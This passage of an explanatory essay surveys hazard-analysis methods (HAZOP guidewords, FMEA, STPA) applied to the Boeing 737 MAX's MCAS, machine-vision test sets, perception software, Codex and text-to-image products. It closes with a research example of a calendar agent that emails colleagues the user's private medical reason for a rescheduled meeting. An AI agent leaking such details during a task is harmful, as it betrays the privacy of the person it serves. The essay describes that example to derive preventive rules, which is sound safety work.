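| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 commands, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
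| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the motor with the nose still trimmed too low, then apparently switched it back on | All 157 people on board died |

The design was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Their final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also covers the airline's maintenance, the replacement of the sensor and the crew's training.

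### Functional hazard assessment

Boeing listed the deviation in a *functional hazard assessment*, a standard method in aviation. Analysts take each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it were lost, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't. These prompts resemble SHARD's "omission", "value" and "commission". The analysts then rate the severity of each result, which determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the company must analyse it.

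The investigators' reports give these ratings for MCAS. The limits are the usual ones in civil aviation.

| Rating | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | MCAS deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No standard figure | MCAS stops working |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | MCAS acts when it should not, in normal flight |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | An MCAS failure in conditions that the aircraft seldom enters |
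| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | None reported |

Boeing classified two hazards from unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning that they could make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. One of them was MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as its limit allowed. Boeing had therefore identified the deviation that the prompt "active when not wanted" is meant to find.

Because Boeing rated the failure "major", it did not have to do the analyses most likely to show that the rating was too low. AirInsight, a trade publication, reports the Indonesian finding that an FMEA and a fault tree were compulsory only for the two higher ratings. An FMEA analyst would have asked what would happen if the sensor read 20 degrees too high, and could have recorded both the unwanted nose-down command and the accompanying alarms in one row of the worksheet.

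Even the "hazardous" rating had less effect than it might have. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system could then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, which was not meant for calculating whether a system is safe enough.

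### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it chose the "major" rating because it assumed pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier. It also assumed they could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance.

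Reaction time mattered because MCAS kept moving the stabiliser while the pilot reacted. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds. But by certification MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees in one go, which takes a little over nine seconds. The recorders on the two accident flights show first movements lasting ten and nine seconds, so both crews probably met something close to the full movement.

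The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It appears in guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events they expected.

Boeing may have had evidence of what a slow reaction could do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, includes a ten-second MCAS test scenario by a Boeing test pilot, labeled "catastrophic".

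The flight before the Lion Air accident partly supports Boeing's reasoning. That crew eventually switched off the motor and landed safely, trimming the aircraft by hand. But they had countered several commands before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain briefly switched the motor back on. They also knew less than they might have, because the description of MCAS had been removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification.

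The Ethiopian crew had more information. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to add an instruction to the flight manual to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Recorder data suggest that the crew did switch it off, but the stabiliser was already well out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. They could then correct it only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force at higher speeds and when the stabiliser is further out of position. The right action could therefore fail if the crew took it too late or in the wrong order.

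### What the simulator left out

Boeing also had pilots assess the unwanted activation in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and watched how the pilots coped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement "regardless of underlying cause".

This sounds reasonable, and FMEA analysts also set the cause aside. But in this case the cause changed what the pilots would experience.

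The bad sensor reading that set off MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other warnings showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots had none of these alarms and faced one problem with one obvious sign, while the accident crews had several alarms, each with a possible checklist. The stick shaker was especially misleading because a pilot who believes a stall warning wants the nose to go down.

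Boeing's testing may have had other gaps. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports the Indonesian finding that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. According to the NTSB, the tests did go to the maximum MCAS could command. Both could be true if the tests used an earlier, lower maximum, but the published accounts don't settle this. When the international panel tried Boeing's engineering simulator, it found that the hand-operated trim wheel did not reproduce the force a pilot would feel in the aircraft.

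### More authority, but no new analysis

At first MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further to compensate, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced what happened to the safety analysis through successive versions of the software's requirements.

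| Version | Content | Safety analysis that the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Failure analysis and system safety assessment |
| D | Low-speed values added during flight tests | None documented |
| E | The version in the certified aircraft | None documented |

According to the NTSB, after Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, pilots reassessed the hazards in a motion simulator and the ratings stayed the same. The panel found no evidence that Boeing also redid the analysis behind those ratings. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the safety assessment when it added low speeds.

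Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. But suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 2. After five rounds the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim, and the next activation takes it to 5 degrees. The Lion Air crew countered the commands for several minutes before they began to fall behind.

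A different shortcut led Boeing to overlook the faulty sensor. Its analysis of how failures spread through the whole aircraft covered only the worst case for angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS had made a single sensor failure dangerous too, and a single failure can be much more common than a double one. If each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance of exactly one failing in a given hour is about 200,000 times the chance of both failing.

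### How much Boeing had foreseen

"MCAS moves the stabiliser to its limit when it should not" is more specific than "the aircraft goes out of control", but it is not yet a specific scenario because it leaves out the sensor, the repeated commands and the alarms. None of the investigators' accounts shows that the safety assessment covered them in combination. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the design process had not identified all the potential hazards of MCAS. Boeing had updated assessments from the previous 737, and the updates seemed to the panel to be a record of a finished design rather than a search for new dangers.

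The panel also thought that if the FAA had looked more closely, it would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that the pilots move with the column. That would have contradicted Boeing's belief that the column alone was enough.

Boeing could still have acted on the deviation. Engineers had to think of a bad reading to decide that MCAS should compare the two sensors, but they could have limited the stabiliser's total movement across repeated MCAS activations without knowing what might trigger them. The "major" rating gave them little reason to look for that remedy. The prompts can therefore be credited with anticipating the deviation, but not the full accident. The later mistakes were in judging the pilots' situation and the severity, and in deciding what to reconsider when the design changed.

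Boeing and the FAA had made similar mistakes before. On the Boeing 787, both knew that the new lithium batteries could catch fire, and in 2007 the FAA set nine special conditions for them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but managers did not support him and left the decision to the Boeing staff who certified designs on the FAA's behalf. Those staff accepted the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013 two aircraft had battery incidents with fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet, then required a steel container with a vent to the outside. This is an even clearer case than MCAS, because somebody had identified the remedy as well as the hazard. The committee's account relies on testimony from a former FAA engineer critical of the agency's management.

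### Whether STPA would have caught it

An STPA team would probably have started in much the same place as Boeing. The unsafe control action "MCAS commands nose-down when the angle of attack is normal" adds little to "uncommanded MCAS activation". The next step might have helped more, because the analysts would have asked why MCAS could give that command. A false sensor reading is one of the first causes STPA prompts analysts to consider, as with Google's quota rightsizer.

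An STPA control diagram would also include the pilots and the information they receive, which would give the analysts reason to ask what a crew would believe with the stick shaker going off. And STPA requires a team to look for causes even when a hazard is classified as only "major".

However, either of the analyses that the "major" rating made optional would probably have led engineers to the sensor without STPA. An STPA team at Boeing could also have assumed that the pilot would correct the trim within four seconds, since the FAA's guidance supported that assumption. The team would have had to repeat its analysis when Boeing introduced the low-speed values during flight tests, which Boeing did not do with the methods it already had.

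Analysts who applied STPA to MCAS after the crashes already knew which sensor had failed and what the pilots had faced, so their analyses can't show that a team in 2016 would have picked out this scenario. A blind study would be a fairer test, but it would be hard to arrange because almost any safety engineer would recognise the aircraft.

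## Guidewords for machine vision

The sensor that set off MCAS measured a single angle, and an angle can be wrong in only a few ways. Even a small black-and-white image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, contains 307,200 brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images is roughly a 1 followed by 739,811 zeros. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these, and SHARD's single guideword "value" gives them little help choosing which ones.

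In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna applied HAZOP's guidewords to computer vision, the use of programs to extract information from images. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA because analysts can use it on systems they know little about, and because they considered guidewords a strong source of inspiration.

Their purpose was to choose better test images. Developers usually test vision programs on public image collections, and programs that score well on them often perform poorly in the real world. In an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger give the example of a self-driving car, which they want engineers to test on the right 100 kilometres instead of a million.

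### Following the light

In machine vision, information flows as light to the camera and as digital data after that. The team divided this route into seven "locations": light sources, the medium the light passes through (such as air or fog), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm that interprets the image.

Zendel and colleagues use the term "visual hazard" for anything along this route that causes a loss of information. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, a visual hazard is usually a cause of a hazard. For example, glare in a camera is harmless by itself, but it can hide a person from a car, which then fails to brake.

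The team used the seven standard guidewords and added ten for space and time. The table applies some of these guidewords to a light source. The middle column gives the team's examples, and the last column adds invented results for a car's camera.

| Guideword | Light source | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More | It shines more strongly than expected | Low sun overexposes the image and hides a pedestrian |
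| As well as | Two lights shine on the same object | A cyclist casts two shadows, and the program takes one for an obstacle |
| Reverse | It casts a shadow instead of providing light | The shadow of an unlit street lamp looks like a lane marking |
| Other than | It gives light with a different texture | An illuminated sign throws a picture onto a wet road |
| Spatial periodic | It projects a repeating pattern | Stripes of light make a plain road look like a crossing |
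| Temporal periodic | It flickers 50 times a second | The camera photographs a lit traffic signal while it is dark |
| Temporal aperiodic | Its brightness fails at random | A parked car seems to appear and disappear |

The flicker illustrates why the team added guidewords. A light that flickers 50 times a second completes a cycle every 20 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond exposure can fall entirely within the dark part. People don't normally notice such fast flicker, and the standard seven guidewords don't lead directly to it. But the analyst also has to know how the equipment works, as with the ethanol in the tank.

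The seven locations had 52 parameters in total, and pairing each parameter with the 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on the analysis. At least three of the authors covered each location, then compared their results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final list had 947 entries. A combination counted as meaningful if any one contributor could interpret it. This rule is more generous than the one in Guiochet's robot studies, which relied on a single analyst.

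One entry combines the guideword "close" with the reflectance of objects. A mirror is closer to the camera than expected, so its reflection fills more of the image and the program treats the reflected scene as real. The entry is fairly specific, but an engineer would still have to identify where a given vehicle might meet a large mirror.

A chemical plant's HAZOP usually applies only to that plant. The Vienna team analysed machine vision in general and published the list for others to filter. The guidewords thus produced a checklist, and its users may struggle with its length, as ICI's engineers did with theirs.

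### Hazards missing from the test images

The team tried the list on stereo vision, in which a program finds the same point in images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between the images. Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels. A point that shifts by 10 pixels is 35 metres away (700 × 0.5 ÷ 10). If the program matches the wrong point and measures a shift of 12 pixels, it calculates a distance of about 29 metres. A blank wall is difficult to match correctly because every part of it looks like a possible match.

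Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged that 552 did not apply to stereo vision and that they could not assess another 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public collections for the remaining 289. The two Middlebury collections show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads filmed from a car.

| Collection | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
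| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The experts' counts for the three collections add up to only 167 hazards, so even if the collections had no hazards in common, at least 122 were missing from all three. Many of the missing hazards involved multiple light sources, the medium or the camera's sensor. The experts divided the hazards among themselves, so they may have overlooked some that were present. But the gap is large, and Zendel (2023) also concludes in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* that existing stereo collections focus on standard situations.

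This is probably the study's most useful result, because developers who see that no test image contains a flickering light can film one without waiting for one to cause an accident.

### Whether the listed hazards are real

The team also tested whether the hazards make vision harder. The experts outlined the affected areas in the images, and the team counted the pixels where each of six stereo programs was wrong by more than two pixels. For every program and collection, the error rate in the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the whole image.

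Small areas might give unusual results simply because they are small. To check this, the researchers moved boxes of the same size to random positions in the same images. Error rates in these boxes were similar to those for whole images, so size did not explain the difference. In a later statistical analysis, the effect was significant for five of the six programs. The sixth, which combines matches made at several scales, showed the same trend, but not significantly.

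The KITTI results are less reliable, because the true distances came from a laser scanner, which can also fail on reflections and very dark surfaces. The scanner gave a distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas. The researchers had to leave out the pixels without a distance, which may have included some of the hardest.

The comparison with random boxes doesn't show how much the guidewords contributed, because the vision experts who marked the images might have picked out equally difficult areas without a list. A second group of experts who were asked only to mark whatever looked difficult would have given a fairer comparison.

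The test also does not show that the list is complete. Suppose a program gets 10% of all pixels wrong and 16% of those in the outlined areas, which cover 5% of the images. The outlined areas then contain only 8% of the errors (0.05 × 16 ÷ 10). Some of the other 92% would have causes on the list, because the experts generally marked only one example of each hazard in each collection, but others might have causes that nobody listed. To find out, researchers would have to start from the errors and check how many had a listed cause.

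KITTI's 26% is a share of the hazards that nine experts thought of, not of all possible hazards. Zendel and colleagues call the share of listed hazards that a collection contains "a measure of completeness", but they did not consider the list final and planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use.

Engineers wrote the rules that all six stereo programs used to match points, rather than having the programs learn them from examples. The results therefore can't show whether the list also describes the weaknesses of neural networks, which adjust millions of internal numbers during training and may rely on patterns that no engineer chose.

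### Neural networks on unfamiliar roads

Three years later, members of the same team applied the list to neural networks. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) is a test for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, person, car and so on. It uses difficult scenes from dashcam videos filmed around the world.

They first removed the entries that did not apply, including most of those about timing, because the network would process only single images. They then merged the rest into ten groups, such as blur, overexposure, particles in the air and problems with the windscreen. They would have preferred to test each hazard separately but could not find enough images, and a blurred image often doesn't show whether the camera moved or was out of focus. Merging made the test practical but lost much of the detail the guidewords had produced. For example,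 "particles" covers mist, fog, rain and snow.

The researchers scored each network by how well its labels overlapped with the correct ones. If 100 pixels show a person and the network labels 80 pixels as "person", 60 of them correctly, the score for that label is 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60) = 50%. The final score is the average over all labels.

| Training images | Score on similar images | Score on WildDash |
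|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mostly from German cities | 63.8% | 15.4% |
| Mapillary, worldwide, about as many images | 50.2% | 27.4% |
| Mapillary, 18,000 images | 52.3% | 29.8% |

The network trained on Cityscapes lost about three-quarters of its score. Variety in the training images seems to have mattered more than their number, because replacing Cityscapes with a similar number of worldwide images added 12 percentage points, and using several times as many worldwide images added only 2.4 more. Visual hazards account for only part of the drop, since WildDash also has unfamiliar streets, vehicles and cameras.

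To isolate each hazard's effect, the researchers sorted the images by whether the hazard was absent, slight or severe. They report that the third network's score dropped by between 3% and 47%, depending on the hazard. The largest drop was from 32.2% without the hazard to 17.0% when it was severe.

The smaller drops may mean very little. According to WildDash, the formula divides the lower of the "slight" and "severe" scores by the higher of the "absent" and "slight" scores, so it can never show an improvement, and chance differences between groups of images tend to look like harm. For one hazard, the network scored 31.0% when it was absent, 28.6% when it was slight and 32.8% when it was severe. The formula counts this as an 8% drop, although the network did best when the hazard was severe.

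The researchers also included 15 images on which they expected a network to fail, such as an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill and an upside-down street. A good system should detect that it can't interpret such images. The third network's confidence was much lower on the altered and out-of-scope images, so engineers could use low confidence as a signal to disregard its labels. This kind of test is valuable for hazards nobody has listed, because a system can flag an image as unreliable without identifying what is wrong with it. But 15 images are a very small sample of the scenes that a car's vision system wasn't designed to handle.

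### A larger test, and its present state

In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues expanded the collection to 5,032 scenes, called WildDash 2, and added tests of statistical significance. The new task, panoptic segmentation, also requires a network to separate individual objects, such as two adjacent cars. They compared a network trained on Mapillary alone with one trained on both Mapillary and WildDash 2.

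| Hazard | Drop, Mapillary only | Drop, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, leaves or unusual markings on the road | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Rain, snow or fog in the air | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Dirt, rain or reflections on the windscreen | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Too little light | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Blur | 22.6% | 15.5% |

All five drops were statistically significant for the first network, but for the second, the drops for blur and airborne particles narrowly missed the usual threshold. These results are better evidence than those from 2018 that hazards from the list affect learned systems. They also show that developers can use such a list to choose training images as well as test images, although the extra training hardly helped with the windscreen.

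Both networks showed a drop of exactly zero for lens distortion, but only 0.1% of the scenes, or about five, had severe distortion, so the result doesn't show that they can cope with it. Unusual vehicles and clothing were a severe hazard in only 0.5% of the scenes. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and write that no description of a vision task can cover every possible variation. Public videos are a poor source of rare events, so a team may list a hazard correctly and still be unable to test for it.

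The WildDash benchmark is still online but not very active. The latest item in its change log is from June 2020, when the second version opened for testing. In April 2026 its leaderboard for panoptic segmentation had three entries. The best network scored 32.4% on normal images, and its score fell by 39% when the windscreen interfered with the view.

Networks were scoring much higher on the first version of WildDash by 2022. Wizwand's *Semantic Segmentation on WildDash 1*, a page that collects published results, lists a score of 69.7% from February of that year. This is more than twice the best score in the original paper, though the two scores may not be for the same images. None of these results shows how the networks in today's cars would perform.

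### Prompts for what the network reports

CV-HAZOP mostly covers what could go wrong between the light source and the camera. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) instead applies guidewords to the output of a self-driving car's perception software. This output is a "world model", a description of the car's surroundings. Molloy and McDermid focus on it because the software that steers and brakes has no other source to check it against.

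McDermid and Molloy went back to the HAZOP list instead of using the five guidewords of SHARD, which McDermid had helped to develop. They thought that SHARD assumes fairly simple information, such as single numbers, and that camera images are much richer. They removed "before" and "after" from the HAZOP list and gave the remaining words meanings that suit perception.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
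|---|---|---|
| No, part of | Something relevant is missing | A pedestrian partly hidden by a tree |
| More | Several things that are not relevant | Joints in concrete, taken for painted taxiway lines |
| Less | Several relevant things are missing | A group of pedestrians, counted as one |
| As well as | Something that is not there | A cloud, displayed as a lorry crossing the road |
| Other than | The wrong kind of thing | The moon, taken for an amber traffic light |
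| Reverse | The wrong sign or direction | A pedestrian walking towards the car, recorded as walking away |
| Early, late | Recognised too soon or too late for safe behaviour | A pedestrian recognised just before impact |
| Intermittent | Present in some images and absent from others, or changing type | An object classed as a vehicle, then as a bicycle |

Molloy and McDermid's examples of the cloud, the moon and the taxiway lines are real mistakes, but they don't show that an analyst would have thought of the moon after reading "other than". Molloy and McDermid also accept that several of the guidewords overlap and that experience might reduce them to two, for things missed and things wrongly detected. A shorter list would save time, but it would give analysts even less help working out what a particular car might miss.

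The guideword "intermittent" was added because of experience with malfunctions. The example given is the accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. With each change, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not use that record to predict that she would cross the road.

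An analyst who already had the word "intermittent" would still have needed to know that the software discarded this record. Without that rule, a changing label might have done little harm. The new guideword should make engineers more likely to ask about such rules in other cars, but it was drawn from past failures and doesn't show that the original list could anticipate this one.

The two sets of prompts work well together. One analyst might list fog that hides distant objects, and another might list a pedestrian whom the software recognises too late. Linking the two gives most of a specific scenario. However, the trained network sits between the fog and the late recognition, and no engineer wrote down a design intent for its internal parts.

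### Wrong answers as failure modes

FMEA analysts can avoid this problem by treating a network's wrong answers as its failures. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published one such method, classification FMEA, in 2019. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and levels of risk in the perception software of self-driving cars. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues worked on a safety case for such software, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

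A hypothetical classifier sorts objects into ten types. Each type can be mistaken for any of the other nine, which gives 90 failure modes. Mistaking a bus for a lorry may hardly matter, while mistaking a pedestrian for a patch of road could be fatal. The analyst can rate the severity of both mistakes without knowing why the network would make them. This is an advantage because engineers often can't explain a neural network's errors.

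The 90 failure modes cover only the ten types that the developers chose. If horses are not among them, no row of the worksheet covers how the network will respond to a horse. An FMEA misses the tank's missing non-return valve in the same way.

### Prompts for data collection and training

A network's mistake may originate in its training. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the system model to include training. Its method, HILLS, applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the network, and the network's internal structure. It adds guidewords such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered.

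They tried HILLS on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

| Level | Deviation | Cause | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | The camera sends no data | The vehicle follows an erratic path | A second guidance system that uses sound |
| Building the network | Wrong label | Someone labels training images incorrectly | Low accuracy | Check the labels |
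| Inside the network | Wrong extraction of image features | An unsuitable setting in one of the layers | Information is lost | Choose a more suitable type of layer |

The first row is close to a specific scenario, because the current can push the vehicle off course while it waits for data. The other two are much vaguer. An engineer can't tell from "low accuracy" which object the network will miss, or when. A more useful entry might be that the people labelling the images marked the dock only in clear water, so the network fails to find it when the water is cloudy. HILLS could lead an analyst to this entry, but the analyst would have to think of cloudy water without its help.

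The entries for the inside of the network are mostly faults that machine-learning engineers already know how to look for. Qi and colleagues think that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so analysts may not need to examine the network's internals. They also admit that the choice of guidewords is fairly subjective. Two experts may choose different words for the same problem, and HILLS could then miss a link between causes at different levels, because it finds these links partly by matching guidewords.

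In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues, several of whom were also on the HILLS team, combined an extended HAZOP with fault trees to set numerical limits for learned components. They express reliability as the probability that a network misclassifies a randomly chosen input. This probability depends on how often the system meets each kind of input in use, so a rare situation that nobody has thought of can make the estimate too optimistic.

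Adding data collection to the system model is still an improvement, because it gives analysts something to apply the prompts to. Using the guideword "part of" on the collection of road images would lead a team to ask which places and kinds of weather the images leave out. For a network trained on Cityscapes, the team could have listed most of the world outside central Europe before anyone ran the WildDash test.

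## Hazard analyses of generative models and coding agents

The design intent of a generative model is hard to state, because the model produces text, images or computer code in response to a typed request, and its developers can't know everything people will ask for. (Developers call the request a "prompt", which is unrelated to the generic prompts of hazard analysis.) A vision network that labels roads has only one task, so an analyst can say what a right answer would be. If someone asks a generative model for 16 pictures of a wedding, an analyst can check that there are 16, but it is much harder to say which pictures would count as deviations.

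### Codex: tests before hazards

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, a language model it trained on public code from GitHub. Safety engineers usually know roughly what a system can do before they list its hazards. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested it first. Codex could often keep track of two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it failed every test that required several processes to run at once and share data correctly.

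The team used these results to judge how likely each hazard was. They rated the use of Codex to build a weapons system "catastrophic" but "improbable", because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. They rated the hazard of Codex adding more bugs to code that already contained a bug as less severe but "probable", which made it unacceptable without further controls.

The first rating would go out of date as models improved, so the team proposed testing Codex's abilities continuously. The team looked for hazards in broad areas such as applications, legal oversight and economic effects. Analysts can use such a list to decide where to look, but it helps them less than a guideword does in working out what might go wrong there.

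### What practitioners expected

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced FMEA and STPA and asked for first impressions. Most participants had been improvising their own methods and welcomed the structure that FMEA and STPA offered.

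They also had doubts. FMEA requires a list of functions, but one research scientist said that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. Others asked how FMEA or STPA would work on a system with no defined application, or with many. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person", and several people wanted evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

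Likelihood was also hard to estimate. The version of FMEA in the interviews multiplies three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. One research scientist said that they often couldn't tell whether a social risk was 10% or 90% likely. A failure that scores 6 for severity and 5 for detection would total 30 with a likelihood score of 1 and 270 with a score of 9, so its ranking would depend mostly on a guess.

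These were reactions to a description, because few of the participants had used STPA. The researchers' next step was to try both methods themselves.

### Two methods on a text-to-image product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They left both methods unchanged to see whether techniques designed for physical accidents would also find social harms. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, then analysed three stages in the life of a product.

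| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method happened to produce 47 entries in total, but the two lists only partly overlap. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

The FMEA of the training data examined six steps that remove unwanted material. For each step, the lead author asked what would happen if the filter did nothing, removed too little, removed too much or did something unintended. These prompts resemble HAZOP's "no", "less", "more" and "other than".

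One of the steps removes text that isn't in English. The analysis suggested that this filter might also remove English words that are new or that only some social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find that the model can't draw what they ask for. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before. It is specific enough that an engineer could check for it by running the filter on a list of recent slang. The researchers did not test a real filter, so their work doesn't show whether the problem occurs.

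The STPA found the same problem with new words. It also found problems between teams that the FMEA had missed. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. The product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it would have no reason to correct the model's settings.

The same person led both analyses and used the same information for each, so finding a problem twice is not independent confirmation.

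Rismani and colleagues judged whether a finding was new by comparing it with published work, but they acknowledge that companies rarely publish details of their internal processes. A rule that arrives too late could therefore be missing from the literature but familiar to people who have worked on product launches. The lost slang is more likely to be a hazard new to the field, though engineers who build language filters may already have known about it.

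The researchers left out the model's internal design because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control diagram. In the FMEA of the product, the model is a single item that generates 16 images for each request. The prompts therefore worked well on the filters, the teams and the artist, but didn't show which images the model might get wrong.

### What had to change in STPA

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They developed it using three systems: a program that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models for planning videos. The steps of STPA stayed the same, but some needed more reinterpretation than others.

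| Step | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Losses include social harms, and the boundary goes around development and use, not around the model | Loss of a patient's privacy |
| Control diagram | A component can change roles | An infection alarm is advice until the hospital requires doctors to act on it |
| Unsafe control actions | Very little, though more depends on the social setting | A developer chooses a filter threshold that lets harmful images through |
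| Loss scenarios | A new class covers systems whose abilities change | Developers retrain a model and its old safeguards no longer fit |

Narrowing the boundary partly solves the problem of design intent. "Use of an image generator" was too vague for the researchers to say which hazards anyone could control. They narrowed it to making and publishing images for one storyboard, a sequence of pictures used to plan a video. Within that boundary, somebody writes the request, sets the filters and decides whether to publish. But the analysis covers only that use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to analyse them all.

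The hospital system shows why the diagram should include the users. Even if the alarm is acceptably accurate in a test, a doctor who trusts it too much may misdiagnose a baby, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this.

Rismani and colleagues describe scenarios in which a system's abilities change as unique to AI. The 737 MAX is a counterexample, because Boeing extended MCAS, apparently without redoing the safety analysis. Retraining probably makes the problem more common, and it is harder to see what has changed in a retrained model than in a revised set of requirements. A prompt about changed abilities is useful for both AI and conventional systems.

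The researchers tried PHASE with students on a graduate course and used their feedback to improve the guideline. They do not report how many hazards the students found or missed. The lead author compared the hazards for the three systems with the literature and consulted experts. This is a reasonable check for mistakes, but it can't show whether the analysis anticipated later failures.

### An assistant that reschedules meetings

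An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects each action and carries it out with tools such as email. Because agents can act directly on the world, STPA's question about unsafe commands is easier to apply to them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason, even though every tool worked correctly and nobody attacked the system.

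Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems before they happen. They list the people affected, what those people value and what they could lose. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. They then ask which behaviour could cause the leak and turn the answer into a rule that software outside the language model can enforce. The rule here is that an email must not contain someone else's private details unless its recipient is entitled to see them. A second rule requires the agent to notify everyone invited whenever it changes an event.

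The worked example does not go through the four kinds of unsafe control action, so it is better evidence for starting from losses than for using the generic prompts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies all four to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of the agent. A search of the agent's possible actions quickly found a leak when the rules were absent, but found none within the limits of the search when they were applied. The researchers had not yet tested the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on private data being labeled correctly and on someone having already thought of the loss.

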